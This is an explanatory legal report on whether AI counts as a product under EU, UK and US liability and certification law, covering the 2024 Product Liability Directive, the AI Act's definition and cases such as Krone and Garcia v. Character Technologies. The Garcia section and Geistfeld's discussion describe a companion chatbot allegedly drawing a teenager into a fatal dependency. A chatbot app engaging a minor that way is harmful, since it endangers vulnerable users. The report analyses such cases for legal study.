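# Classifying AI as ordinary software: effects on liability and certification

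## What a legal class decides, and how AI differs from other software

The legal classification of artificial intelligence (AI) is the choice of which body of law applies to an AI system: the law of services, general product law, the law of one industry such as medical devices, or a law written for AI alone. A supplier's legal duties depend on this choice. If a court regards a program as a product, the injured person and the supplier argue about whether it was defective; if the court regards it as a service, they usually argue about whether the supplier was careless. A company must show evidence that a medical device is safe before selling it, but it can sell a spreadsheet without such evidence.

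### Liability and certification

A product's legal class affects both liability and certification. Liability law determines who pays after the product causes harm, and certification rules determine beforehand whether it may be sold.

Liability comes in two main forms. Under fault liability, the victim must prove that someone was careless, as when a garage forgets to tighten a wheel and it comes off. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay even if it took every care. If a bottle bursts in a customer's hand, the bottler owes compensation even if its checks were the best in the trade. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. EU law has had strict liability for products since 1985. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces the 1985 law, calls liability without fault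 the "sole means of adequately addressing" the fair sharing of risk in modern production. Victims can still sue for breach of contract or for fault under national law.

EU law requires the maker of a regulated product to carry out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the legal requirements. *Conformity assessment*, an EU guide for businesses, describes two routes. For some products, the manufacturer alone analyses the risks, checks the product against the rules and files the proof in its technical documentation. Other products need a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products of that kind. A body designated for machinery, for example, has no authority to certify protective equipment.

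Harmonised standards make either route easier. These are technical standards from the European standards organisations, and a maker that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take the matching legal requirement as met. Makers may choose another method, but they then have to explain more in their documentation. AI has only one harmonised standard so far, EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it took legal effect on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management of organisations that provide AI systems. It covers how a company runs its work, so a company can follow it fully without learning how accurate its AI system has to be. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service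 updated in October 2026, reports that the other standards for high-risk AI were still in development. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

### The scan program

The scan program, an invented example, is hospital software that marks suspected tumours on chest scans for a radiologist to look at. It has three versions.

- Version 1 follows hand-written rules. Its developers decided that the program should mark any roundish spot above a certain size and brightness, and they typed in the limits.
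- Version 2 is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations whose numerical settings (the weights) come from training on past scans that radiologists had labelled. The company froze the weights before sale.
- Version 3 sends each scan to a general-purpose AI model, a model able to do many different tasks and on which other companies build products. The model's developer updates it every month.

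On the radiologist's screen the three could look identical.

### Four legal treatments

The law might not class software as a product. This was arguable under the 1985 Directive (Council Directive 85/374/EEC, the EU's first product liability law), and the European Parliament and Council cited legal uncertainty about the word "product" as a reason for replacing the directive. Suppose version 1 misses a tumour. If the program is not a product, the patient has no strict liability claim against the software company and must prove carelessness or rely on a contract. Patients seldom have a contract with the company that wrote the hospital's software.

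Lawmakers can instead count AI as software and software as a product, as they did in the 2024 Directive. According to the European Parliament's summary, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Its recitals (the numbered explanations before the binding articles) list AI systems alongside operating systems and apps, and treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. All three versions of the scan program then fall under the same liability rules, and nobody has to decide which of them is "really" AI. This is a large practical advantage, given the problems with definitions described below. But liability law alone doesn't require anyone to inspect the program before the company supplies it to a hospital.

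A third treatment classifies AI as part of a sector product. Officials certify a medical device, a car or an aircraft, and the AI inside is one component among others. They ask about the dangers of that sector, which for the scan program are missed tumours and needless biopsies, whichever technique produced them. Under this treatment, a scan program and a program that sorts job applications are unrelated, even if both run on the same model.

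Finally, the law can treat AI as a class of its own, as the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) does. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives the official reason, which is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, and existing legislation offers some protection but not enough. Belonging to this class brings few duties by itself. The strict requirements apply to AI systems that are high-risk because of their use or because they belong to a regulated product. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed these requirements to December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

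The AI Act sets out what companies must do before and during sale, but it gives an injured patient no general claim for compensation. A separate class for AI in liability law is still a proposal. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, argues for strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator liable to the victim.

A legislature can use several treatments at once, as the EU does. Version 2 of the scan program can be a product when a patient sues, a medical device when a notified body examines it, and an AI system under the AI Act. How far the AI Act applies to such products depends on whether Section A or Section B of its Annex I lists the sector's own law.

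### What makes a program an AI system

Treating AI as a separate legal class requires a definition of AI, which the AI Act gives in Article 3(1). The 2026 amendment left that definition unchanged. In the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, an online copy of the amended text, an AI system is a machine-based system that is designed to work with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. Whether its objectives are explicit or implicit, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs can affect the physical world or a virtual one, and the article's examples include decisions, recommendations, predictions and content.

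Most of those elements exclude very little software. Every program runs on a machine. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, treat a system as autonomous enough if it takes typed input and produces an output by itself, as much old software does. The definition says only that a system "may" adapt after deployment, so version 2's frozen weights do not exclude it. The definition therefore relies mainly on inference to separate AI systems from other software.

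Engineers normally use "inference" to mean running a finished model on new data, but the legal meaning is wider. The European Commission's *Recital 12*, which explains the definition, includes the capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which mostly concerns how the system was built. The recital excludes systems whose rules were defined solely by "natural persons". Similarly, "ordinary software" here means a program that follows rules its developers wrote and that they can check against written requirements.

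Many statistical techniques fall between the two. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) sorts the techniques into five levels by how much of the rule from input to output comes from data.

| Level | What comes from the data | Example | AI system under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hard-coded rules | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula of fixed form | Logistic regression | Unclear |
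| 2 | The choice among ready-made forms | Regression with automatic choice of variables | Unclear |
| 3 | The structure of the rule | Decision tree | Yes |
| 4 | Also the features that represent the input | Neural network | Yes |

Suppose a spreadsheet formula marks a spot on a scan if its diameter is 10 millimetres or more. A person chose the formula and the limit, so this is level 0. The guidelines expressly exclude standard spreadsheet software without AI functions.

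A logistic regression turns measurements into a probability. With one measurement, the diameter *d*, it has the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wd + b))

where *w* and *b* are two numbers that a computer fits to past cases. Say the fit gives *w* = 0.4 and *b* = −4. A spot of 10 millimetres then gets a probability of 0.5, and a spot of 15 millimetres gets about 0.88. Anyone could type the finished formula into a spreadsheet, where it would give the same answers. Had a doctor picked 0.4 and −4 by judgement, the program would sit at level 0. It sits at level 1 only because the numbers came from data.

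The dispute over whether that is enough began before the guidelines appeared. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that a disagreement between Commission departments over logistic regression was delaying the guidelines. Lenders use the technique for credit scoring, which the AI Act lists as a high-risk use, so whether it counts as AI determines whether a bank's standard tool carries the full set of duties or none of them.

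The published guidelines did not settle whether regression models are AI systems. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve or speed up "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods", on the ground that these have the capacity to infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Under recital 12, however, the capacity to infer is itself what goes beyond basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties pointed out this contradiction in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It also found it bizarre to treat long use of a method as a sign that the method is not AI. On its reading, paragraph 42 excludes regression only when it aids optimisation, and a regression that helps decide who gets a public benefit is an AI system. The German Financial and Insurance Industry's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of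 the AI Act* takes the opposite position, that regression models standing alone are not AI systems. In November 2025 ECB Banking Supervision, which oversees the euro area's large banks, noted that there was "no clarity yet".

The wording seems to support the civil liberties group, since coefficients fitted to past borrowers are a model derived from data, but the apparent purpose of paragraph 42 supports the banks. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

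Poretschkin also ran an experiment showing that two scorecards can perform almost identically but be classified differently. It used records of 150,000 borrowers to build two credit scorecards, both ending in a logistic regression. For one, an algorithm chose the income bands and other cut-off points, then selected the variables. For the other, people made those choices by hand using statistical tables. On a common measure of how well a model ranks bad risks above good ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the automated card scored 0.8517 and the manual card 0.8502. For one variable, a borrower's past late payments of 30 to 59 days, the points they assigned differed by at most one. But the automated card belongs at level 3, inside the definition, while the manual card belongs at level 1, where it is unclear whether the definition applies. Poretschkin adds that if staff replace the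 algorithm's cut-off points with their own, that source of inference disappears. A bank could thus bring its scorecard closer to falling outside the definition without changing much for the borrower.

The neural network is clearly an AI system. It learns even the features it uses to describe a scan, and the guidelines list diagnostic systems trained on expert-labelled medical images as an example of AI. Versions 2 and 3 are therefore both AI systems.

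Version 1's exclusion from the legal definition of AI is less certain than it looks, because the definition does not exactly separate written from learned behaviour. Besides machine learning, recital 12 covers "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The European Commission's guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis among these, although those systems learned nothing from data, but elsewhere the guidelines mention "non-AI medical device expert systems". Version 1 most likely falls outside the definition because it uses fixed limits for size and brightness. It could well fall within it if its developers had instead encoded radiologists' knowledge as a store of facts and used a reasoning engine to combine them.

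### Technical features that matter to the law

Five features of AI cause problems for rules that were developed for other products. The scan program has some of these features to a much greater degree than others.

Most of the other differences arise because AI learns its behaviour from data. If version 1 misses a tumour because a developer typed the wrong limit, an expert witness can find the line and show it to the court. Version 2 has no such line. It may have missed the tumour because of its training scans, perhaps because too few came from patients with scarred lungs, so the evidence has to come from the data and the training rather than the code.

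AI systems also lack a complete specification, a written statement of what the system should do in every case. Companies train networks to find tumours largely because no one can write down what every tumour looks like in pixels. This makes checking harder, because formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a given property) needs the property spelled out first. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety requirements for machines with learned components as scattered across regulations, incident reports, expert knowledge and unstated human expectations.

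*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) disputes that baffling misbehaviour is new or special to AI. It points out that verifying any system rests on strong assumptions, and that components which each meet their specification can still fail together. One of its examples is the FDIV bug, a division error in an Intel processor that complete testing would have revealed. The objection is fair, but a difference remains in what testers can check against. Every division has a right answer, but when an AI system assesses a faint shadow on a lung, the tester may have only the opinions of radiologists who disagree.

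Nearly all modern software changes after sale, and the 2024 Directive accounts for this by treating a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Version 3 is more complicated because the company that sells the scan program may change nothing for a year while the model underneath it changes twelve times. An update that improves the model's prose could make it worse at reading scans.

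Opacity means that people cannot trace why a system gave a particular output. Version 1 can report which limit a spot exceeded. Version 2 calculates its score through a vast number of multiplications, so a patient who has to prove a defect may have little evidence beyond the score.

Only version 3 has the last feature, many uses. Product rules usually start from an intended purpose, the use the maker states for the product. Under the AI Act's definition, a general-purpose AI model can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and its developer may never have thought of chest scans. The hospital's supplier built a medical product on a model that had no medical purpose when its developer released it.

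## Product, service or information: when software falls under strict liability

Strict liability applies only to products, so a claimant must first show that the thing that hurt them was a product, then that it was defective. The provider of a service, such as a repair or a diagnosis, is usually liable only for negligence. Judges have been reluctant to impose strict liability for information, such as the contents of a book or newspaper. Software is hard to classify because it can look like any of these. For example, a hospital buys a program that reads scans as it would buy equipment, but the program does part of a radiologist's work, and its only output is information, in the form of marks on an image.

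### Software under the 1985 Directive

The 1985 Directive defined a product as any movable, including one built into another movable or into a building, and it expressly included electricity. In continental European law, a movable is property other than land and buildings. Lawyers disagreed about whether the word covered intangible things, and both sides could cite electricity. Lawmakers may have named it because intangible things were otherwise excluded, or as an example showing that a product did not have to be tangible. In 1988 the European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the directive covered software, but courts were free to disagree.

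Whether strict liability applied depended largely on how the software reached the customer. If a washing machine flooded a kitchen because its program failed, the machine was the product and the faulty program made it defective. Software on a disc at least had a tangible carrier, but a program that the customer downloaded, or used over the internet on the supplier's computers, did not. So a patient might have had a strict liability claim if the scan program came inside the scanner, and no such claim if the hospital reached the same code through a browser.

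A hospital that uses someone else's faulty equipment is providing a service, so the Product Liability Directive does not govern its liability. The EU's Court of Justice held this in *Dutrueux* (2011), after a heated mattress burned a 13-year-old patient during an operation in Besançon. France could still hold its hospitals liable without fault under its own law. By the same reasoning, a hospital that runs someone else's faulty scan program is not liable as the program's producer.

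### Wrong advice in a newspaper

The leading case on information is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *VI v KRONE* (2021). On 31 December 2016, an Austrian newspaper printed a column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. According to *Advocate General at the ECJ*, a note by the law firm reuschlaw, the column told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the instructions and suffered a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher and lost in two Austrian courts. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the EU court whether a physical copy of a newspaper with a wrong health tip could be a defective product.

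According to 2TG's *VI v KRONE* (2021), a case note from a barristers' chambers, Advocate General Hogan, who advised the court before it ruled, considered the claim to be essentially about a service, namely advice to consumers. The court agreed. It reasoned that the advice had nothing to do with the printed newspaper, which was only its medium. The error in the advice concerned neither how the publisher presented the newspaper nor how a reader was meant to use it, so it was not a defect in the newspaper.

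The directive would have applied if the ink had poisoned the reader, because her complaint would then have been about the newspaper as a physical object. It would also have applied if the same error had appeared on the label of a jar of horseradish, because courts consider a product's presentation, including its instructions, when deciding whether the product is safe. The ruling, as quoted by Courthouse News, covers advice that "concerns the use of another physical item". It did not settle whether the directive applies when a product's own function is to give advice.

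### What the 2024 Directive counts as a product

In Article 4(1) of the 2024 Directive, lawmakers settled whether software counts as a product. A product is still any movable, but the definition now expressly includes software, raw materials and digital manufacturing files (the instructions a machine such as a 3D printer uses to make an object) alongside electricity.

In recital 13, the European Parliament and Council explained that software is a product however a company supplies it, whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription service. A scan program that runs in a browser is therefore now treated the same way as one built into a scanner. The developer of any software, not only the provider of an AI system, counts as its manufacturer.

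The same recital states that information is not a product, so strict liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as media files and e-books, or to "the mere source code of software". A faulty routine printed in a textbook is therefore information, but a company that runs it inside a medical device has made a product. The recital gives a reason for this difference by describing software as capable of causing damage "through its execution".

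This limit appears only in the recital. Article 4(1) does not mention information. EU courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article, so a claimant could argue that this one should not narrow the meaning of "software" in the binding text. The defendant would answer that the recital only confirms existing law, because the court had already held in *Krone* that information is not a movable.

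### Services that a product needs

The directive does not apply to services as such. Recital 17 makes an exception for related services, which are digital services so closely tied to a product that it could not perform one of its functions without them. Examples include a voice assistant that controls other devices, a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge, and the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. If the product's manufacturer controls such a service, it counts as a component of the product, and a fault in the service can make the whole product defective.

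Information can fall within strict liability when it is supplied as part of a product. Under recital 17, a traffic data feed is a component of the navigation system that uses it. If the feed falsely reports a closed road as open and the system sends a driver into a construction site, the driver may therefore have a claim against the system's manufacturer, even though the only fault was false information. The same false report in a newspaper would fall outside strict liability under *Krone*.

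The exception also matters for version 3 of the scan program, because another company runs the model it uses. The seller of the scan program is the manufacturer of the finished product, and the model is a component, either as software or as a related service. The directive lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. Article 4(1) covers software whether or not it is an AI system, and a model that answers requests over a network is software by any normal meaning of the word. Recital 13 mentions providers of AI systems, and the AI Act distinguishes systems from models, but this seems a weak reason to exclude the model.

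### Free and open-source software

Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use, change and pass on. According to Recital 14, the exclusion is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation, and putting such software on an open repository does not by itself place it on the market.

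The exclusion depends on the commercial setting as well as the licence. Software that a company supplies for a price is covered even if its code is open. So is software that a company supplies in exchange for personal data, unless the company uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

Suppose volunteers release a free neural network for finding spots on X-rays, and a company builds it into version 2 of its software. Under recital 15, a patient harmed by a defect in the network can sue the company but not the volunteers, because they never placed anything on the market. The company bears the whole risk of a part it did not write and cannot recover its losses from anyone, so it has a good reason to test the network before using it.

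It is less clear whether strict liability applies when a large company publishes a model's weights free of charge. The company may still profit from the model, for example by selling the computing power on which customers run it. Recital 14 covers software that a company supplies "in the course of a commercial activity" but does not specify how direct the link with earnings has to be.

### Which states have put it into force

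A directive does not normally bind companies by itself. Each EU state has to transpose it into national law, and the deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that a correction to the official text moved the cut-off for the new rules from 9 to 8 December 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules.

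With less than four months left, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 states had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, and the firm expected Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven, including France, had taken first steps but had not published a draft. The firm found no public progress in the other five, which included Spain and Portugal.

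Some states were still far from ready days before the deadline. Januschewsky (*Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria had finished consulting on its draft on 12 November but the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Januschewsky, who builds software in Austria, considers the new liability more important than the AI Act for small firms that write their own programs.

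If a state misses the deadline for transposing the directive, a patient who sues the maker of the scan program there has to rely on the old national law, because a private person cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a company. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, and they may have room to include software where the law says only "movable". The patient might also claim compensation from the state for its delay, but that means a second lawsuit.

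Once the national laws are in place, the definition of a product should be the same across the EU. As Reed Smith explains, the directive generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or milder rules, and the definition is not one of the exceptions.

### A chatbot that states a wrong drug dose

The 2024 Directive makes most software easy to classify, but it is much less clear about software whose only output is text that people read and act on.

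Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. A usual single dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, or 180 milligrams for this child, but the chatbot outputs 1,800. The parent gives that amount, and the child is hospitalised with liver damage. The company supplied the chatbot commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026, so the chatbot is a product and the company is its manufacturer. Lawyers for the two sides would disagree about whether the software or the information caused the injury.

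The family's lawyer would argue that the software caused the harm. The program computed the figure of 1,800 when the parent asked, rather than retrieving text that someone had written and stored, so it caused the damage "through its execution". On this argument, *Krone* would not apply, because the newspaper only carried advice that somebody else had written and would have been the same newspaper without the horseradish column. A chatbot's function is to produce answers, so an error in an answer is an error in how the product works, like a wrong reading from a thermometer.

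The company's lawyer would start with recital 13, which says that information is not a product, and argue that the parent received only information. The advice concerned a separate physical item, a medicine, just as the column concerned horseradish. If an e-book had contained the same wrong dose, the family would have had no strict liability claim, and the company could ask why the law should treat an identical sentence differently because a program composed it. The lawyer would add that the child came to harm only because a parent believed the chatbot's answer and acted on it.

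That last argument would exclude far more than chatbots. The scan program also produces only information, and a tumour it fails to mark goes untreated only because a radiologist relied on the result. The same is true of a program that calculates radiation doses for a technician to enter. If software is not treated as the cause of harm whenever a human reads its output first, the directive would not cover most diagnostic software. Lawmakers can hardly have intended this, since they named AI systems among the products and the AI Act defines an AI system by the outputs it generates, including "content" and "recommendations".

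The company could argue more narrowly that a general chatbot differs from a radiation calculator. The calculator has one job, and a buyer is entitled to expect correct numbers from it. The chatbot also writes poems and answers questions about football, so its answers about medicine might resemble conversation more than measurement. This distinction is fair, but it does not put a program in the same category as a newspaper. It seems to belong to the later question of how much safety people may expect from the product.

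The family's position therefore looks stronger if the system composed the answer itself. It weakens if the chatbot found a leaflet with a misprint online and quoted it word for word, because the chatbot then resembles the newspaper in *Krone*, which passed on another author's mistake. Many real answers fall between these two cases, since chatbots often paraphrase the pages they find, and a family might struggle to find out whether the extra zero came from the leaflet or the model. Until the Court of Justice rules on such a case, neither side can be sure of winning.

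If the information argument succeeded, the family could still sue for carelessness under national law. It would have to show what the company should have done differently, such as checking doses against a medical reference. If the software argument succeeded, the family would still have to prove a defect, though presumptions would help in some cases.

### The British proposals

The United Kingdom has left the EU, so it does not have to follow the 2024 Directive. Great Britain still applies Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the 1985 Directive. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes Part 1 as covering physical products, so whether it covers software that a consumer downloads is about as uncertain as it was under the old EU law.

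The Law Commission, the public body that recommends law reform for England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) asked whether the definition of "product" should be widened to include software. In the consultation it opened on 8 October 2026, the commission provisionally concluded that it should. Its project page, *Product liability*, lists software and AI systems as products, whether they come on a physical medium, inside another object or purely in digital form. A wider definition of "supply" would cover downloads.

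The British proposal also counts "the design components and features of social media and other online platforms" as products, which the EU definition does not mention. A lawyer in the EU could argue that a video platform's software includes its autoplay function, but the platform would reply that it provides a service. Under the British proposal, the function itself could be the product, and a claimant could challenge it without blaming any particular video.

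A definition that names features might also help the family sue over the wrong dose. They could argue that the missing dose check was a fault in the chatbot's design, however a court classified the sentence on the screen. That argument might not work, because a judge could still see the claim as a complaint about bad advice.

These proposals are provisional. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, the commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a law. In the meantime, people in England harmed by a chatbot depend mainly on older rules about carelessness. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on a draft statement about these rules until February 2026. According to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability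 for AI harms*, the draft treats negligent misstatement and defamation as the main common-law routes when a chatbot produces false statements, with negligent misstatement relevant where the harm is economic. For physical harm, the draft considers how far the 1987 Act applies.

### The American tradition of tangible goods

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so there is no single American definition of a product. Many courts start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by judges and scholars that has no force until a court adopts it. Section 19 defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things can also be products if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property. Services, even commercial ones,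 are not products.

The classic case on information is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. A federal appeals court in California held that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

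Earlier decisions had treated aeronautical charts as products. The judges distinguished the charts from the encyclopedia by calling them highly technical tools, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was like a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might also count as a product if it fails to produce the result its makers designed it to produce.

A chatbot fits badly on either side of the comparison between a pilot's chart and the mushroom book. A pilot reads a chart for one kind of fact and has no time to doubt it, and a worried parent might read a dose from a chatbot the same way. But a chatbot can also explain how to use a compass, and then it serves the same role as the mushroom book.

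### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known American ruling on a chatbot concerns the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. He killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with invented characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Her claims included strict liability for defective design and failure to warn.

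The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, let most of the claims continue.

The judge held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims so far as they arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. This ruling was narrower than many reports suggested. Garcia had complained, among other things, that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and the judge could treat these as faults in the app's design.

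The company also argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, gives its users a right to receive the chatbot's output. Judge Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. In her view, the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model that powers chatbots). She left the question open for later in the case.

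Google had argued that it neither made nor ran the app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable if the component was defective or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product. Garcia alleged that Google had helped to integrate its models into Character.AI, and the judge found this enough for the claim to continue. This is the American counterpart of the question about version 3, where the supplier of the underlying model might have to pay along with the company that puts its name on the product. The ruling in *Garcia* depended on Google's alleged role in building the app, so it would not automatically apply to a developer that only sells access to a model.

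None of these points reached a final decision. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case and lawsuits by other families in several states, on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may follow it if they find it persuasive, but they don't have to.

### Rulings on both sides

Before Judge Conway separated an app's features from its content, a federal judge in California had done something similar in lawsuits over social media. In November 2023, that judge examined the features of several platforms one by one and allowed product claims about some of them, such as weak parental controls. A month earlier, in parallel cases over largely the same apps, a state judge in Los Angeles had refused to treat the platforms as products at all.

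The Los Angeles cases continued as negligence claims. In March 2026 a jury there found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said their platforms had addicted her as a child, and awarded her $6 million in total. A claimant can therefore win without establishing that software is a product, but she has to prove carelessness. Even if a court accepts that software is a product, a claim that it was defective may still fail. In February 2026 a Phoenix jury rejected a claim that the Uber app was defective, though it held Uber responsible on another ground for a driver's assault on a passenger.

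Courts still disagree about when software is a product. A paper by Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University, presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), describes judges as deciding case by case on a mixture of grounds. In one of her examples, courts treated the same online gambling app as a product in one state but not in another.

Even if a court accepts that an app is a product, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act may bar the claim. It protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that others provide. In *M.P. v. Meta Platforms* (2025), the daughter of a pastor who died in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's recommendation system was a defective product that had helped to radicalise the killer. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred her claim, because it regarded choosing and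 arranging other people's posts as publishing. A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to this protection, since its own model generates the text. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case against it.

### A test based on what the output promises

Mark Geistfeld of New York University has tried to find a principle behind these decisions. His paper, presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026), starts from the problem that an AI companion and a program that writes short stories both produce only words. If words were never products, strict liability would not cover a companion that draws a teenager into a fatal dependency, but if they always were, it would also cover every bad short story.

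Geistfeld argues that courts ask about tangibility because it usually indicates whether they can judge an item's safety without examining how carefully its provider behaved. Some information can be judged this way. Representational content reports an existing fact, so it is either true or false, and a company that sells it implies that it is true. Judgment-based content, such as fiction, cannot be assessed apart from the provider's discretion. A companion app for adolescents can still be judged this way, because marketing it to them implies that its conversations, taken together, will be reasonably safe. Geistfeld also asks whether sellers can pass the item along a chain of distribution, as they ordinarily can with commercial AI systems.

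Under this test, the wrong dose looks like a product, because a court can compare 1,800 milligrams with a medical reference without asking how the company trained its model. The test is less helpful when the child also has a liver disease and doctors would disagree about the right amount, because the answer then contains both fact and judgment.

Whether a mushroom is poisonous is a matter of fact, and so is whether horseradish should be applied for two minutes or two hours. If representational content can be a product, the older decisions in *Winter* and *Krone* are therefore also hard to defend, at least where a publisher sells the information commercially. A court that adopted Geistfeld's test for chatbots would have to explain why publishers of reference books should remain exempt, or accept that they should not.

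### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could define AI systems as products under federal law, which would remove the need to argue by analogy. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to do this, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would let people sue developers over defective design, missing warnings, broken express promises or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the next Congress meets in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

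The bill defines an AI system very broadly, as software that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions for a given objective, using machine learning, statistical or symbolic models, or other computational methods, "whether dynamic or static". This clearly includes logistic regression. It probably also includes version 1 of the scan program, since its hand-written limits are a static method of recommending which spots a radiologist should examine. The bill would therefore bring much ordinary software under federal product liability. Its broad definition avoids the European argument over what counts as inference, but a developer of simple rule-based software could face the same federal claims as the developer of a chatbot.

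Under the definition, the chatbot in the dose case would be a product, and the family would not have to compare it to a chart or a compass. The speech defence that Judge Conway left open would remain unresolved. The First Amendment limits what Congress can do by statute, so if a court decided that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, the company could raise that defence against a claim under the new law too.

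## Defect and proof: what safety the law expects of a system that learns

Once a court accepts that a program is a product, the next question is whether it was defective. Lawyers do not yet agree on what "defective" means for a program that learned its behaviour from data.

Suppose the scan program misses 4% of tumours, while radiologists working without it miss 8%. One day it fails to mark a large, bright tumour that any radiologist would have seen. The hospital's radiologist has come to trust the program and only glances at the unmarked scan. Another doctor finds the cancer nine months later, after it has spread, and the patient sues the company that sold the program.

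### The test in Article 7

Under Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect, or less safe than EU or national law requires. The injured person's own expectations do not count. The court must consider all the circumstances, including nine that the article lists.

American law, unlike the directive, sorts defects into kinds, and these help to explain why AI is difficult. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, notes that a manufacturing defect is simple to establish because the court only compares the item with the manufacturer's own specification. A cracked bottle, for example, differs from the bottle the factory meant to make. For a design defect, the court must first decide how safe the design should have been. Copies of a program are normally identical, so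 when one misses a tumour, the question is nearly always whether the design was defective.

One circumstance on the list is the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. Version 2 has frozen weights and does not learn in the hospital, so this circumstance matters less for it than for a program that adjusts itself to each hospital's scans, or for version 3, whose underlying model changes every month.

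Another factor is reasonably foreseeable use. The European Parliament and Council extended this in recital 31 to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A radiologist hurrying over the unmarked scans on a day with 80 to read is just as foreseeable. The company can't avoid liability by printing "always examine every scan in full" in the manual, because under the same recital a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

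The court also considers the foreseeable effect of other products used with the program. If the company trained version 2 on images from older scanners, and hospitals predictably buy newer scanners that produce sharper images, a drop in accuracy on the new images counts against the program even though its code hasn't changed.

The last circumstance on the list may help the patient most. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, Article 7 requires courts to consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. This matters because defect normally concerns danger rather than usefulness, and a program that fails to mark a tumour has, in a sense, only been useless. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example, and the scan program does a similar job.

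### Unexpected behaviour

Under Recital 32, the directive's most direct statement about learning systems, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop "unexpected behaviour" is responsible for any resulting harm. The manufacturer therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the system learned the mistake on its own.

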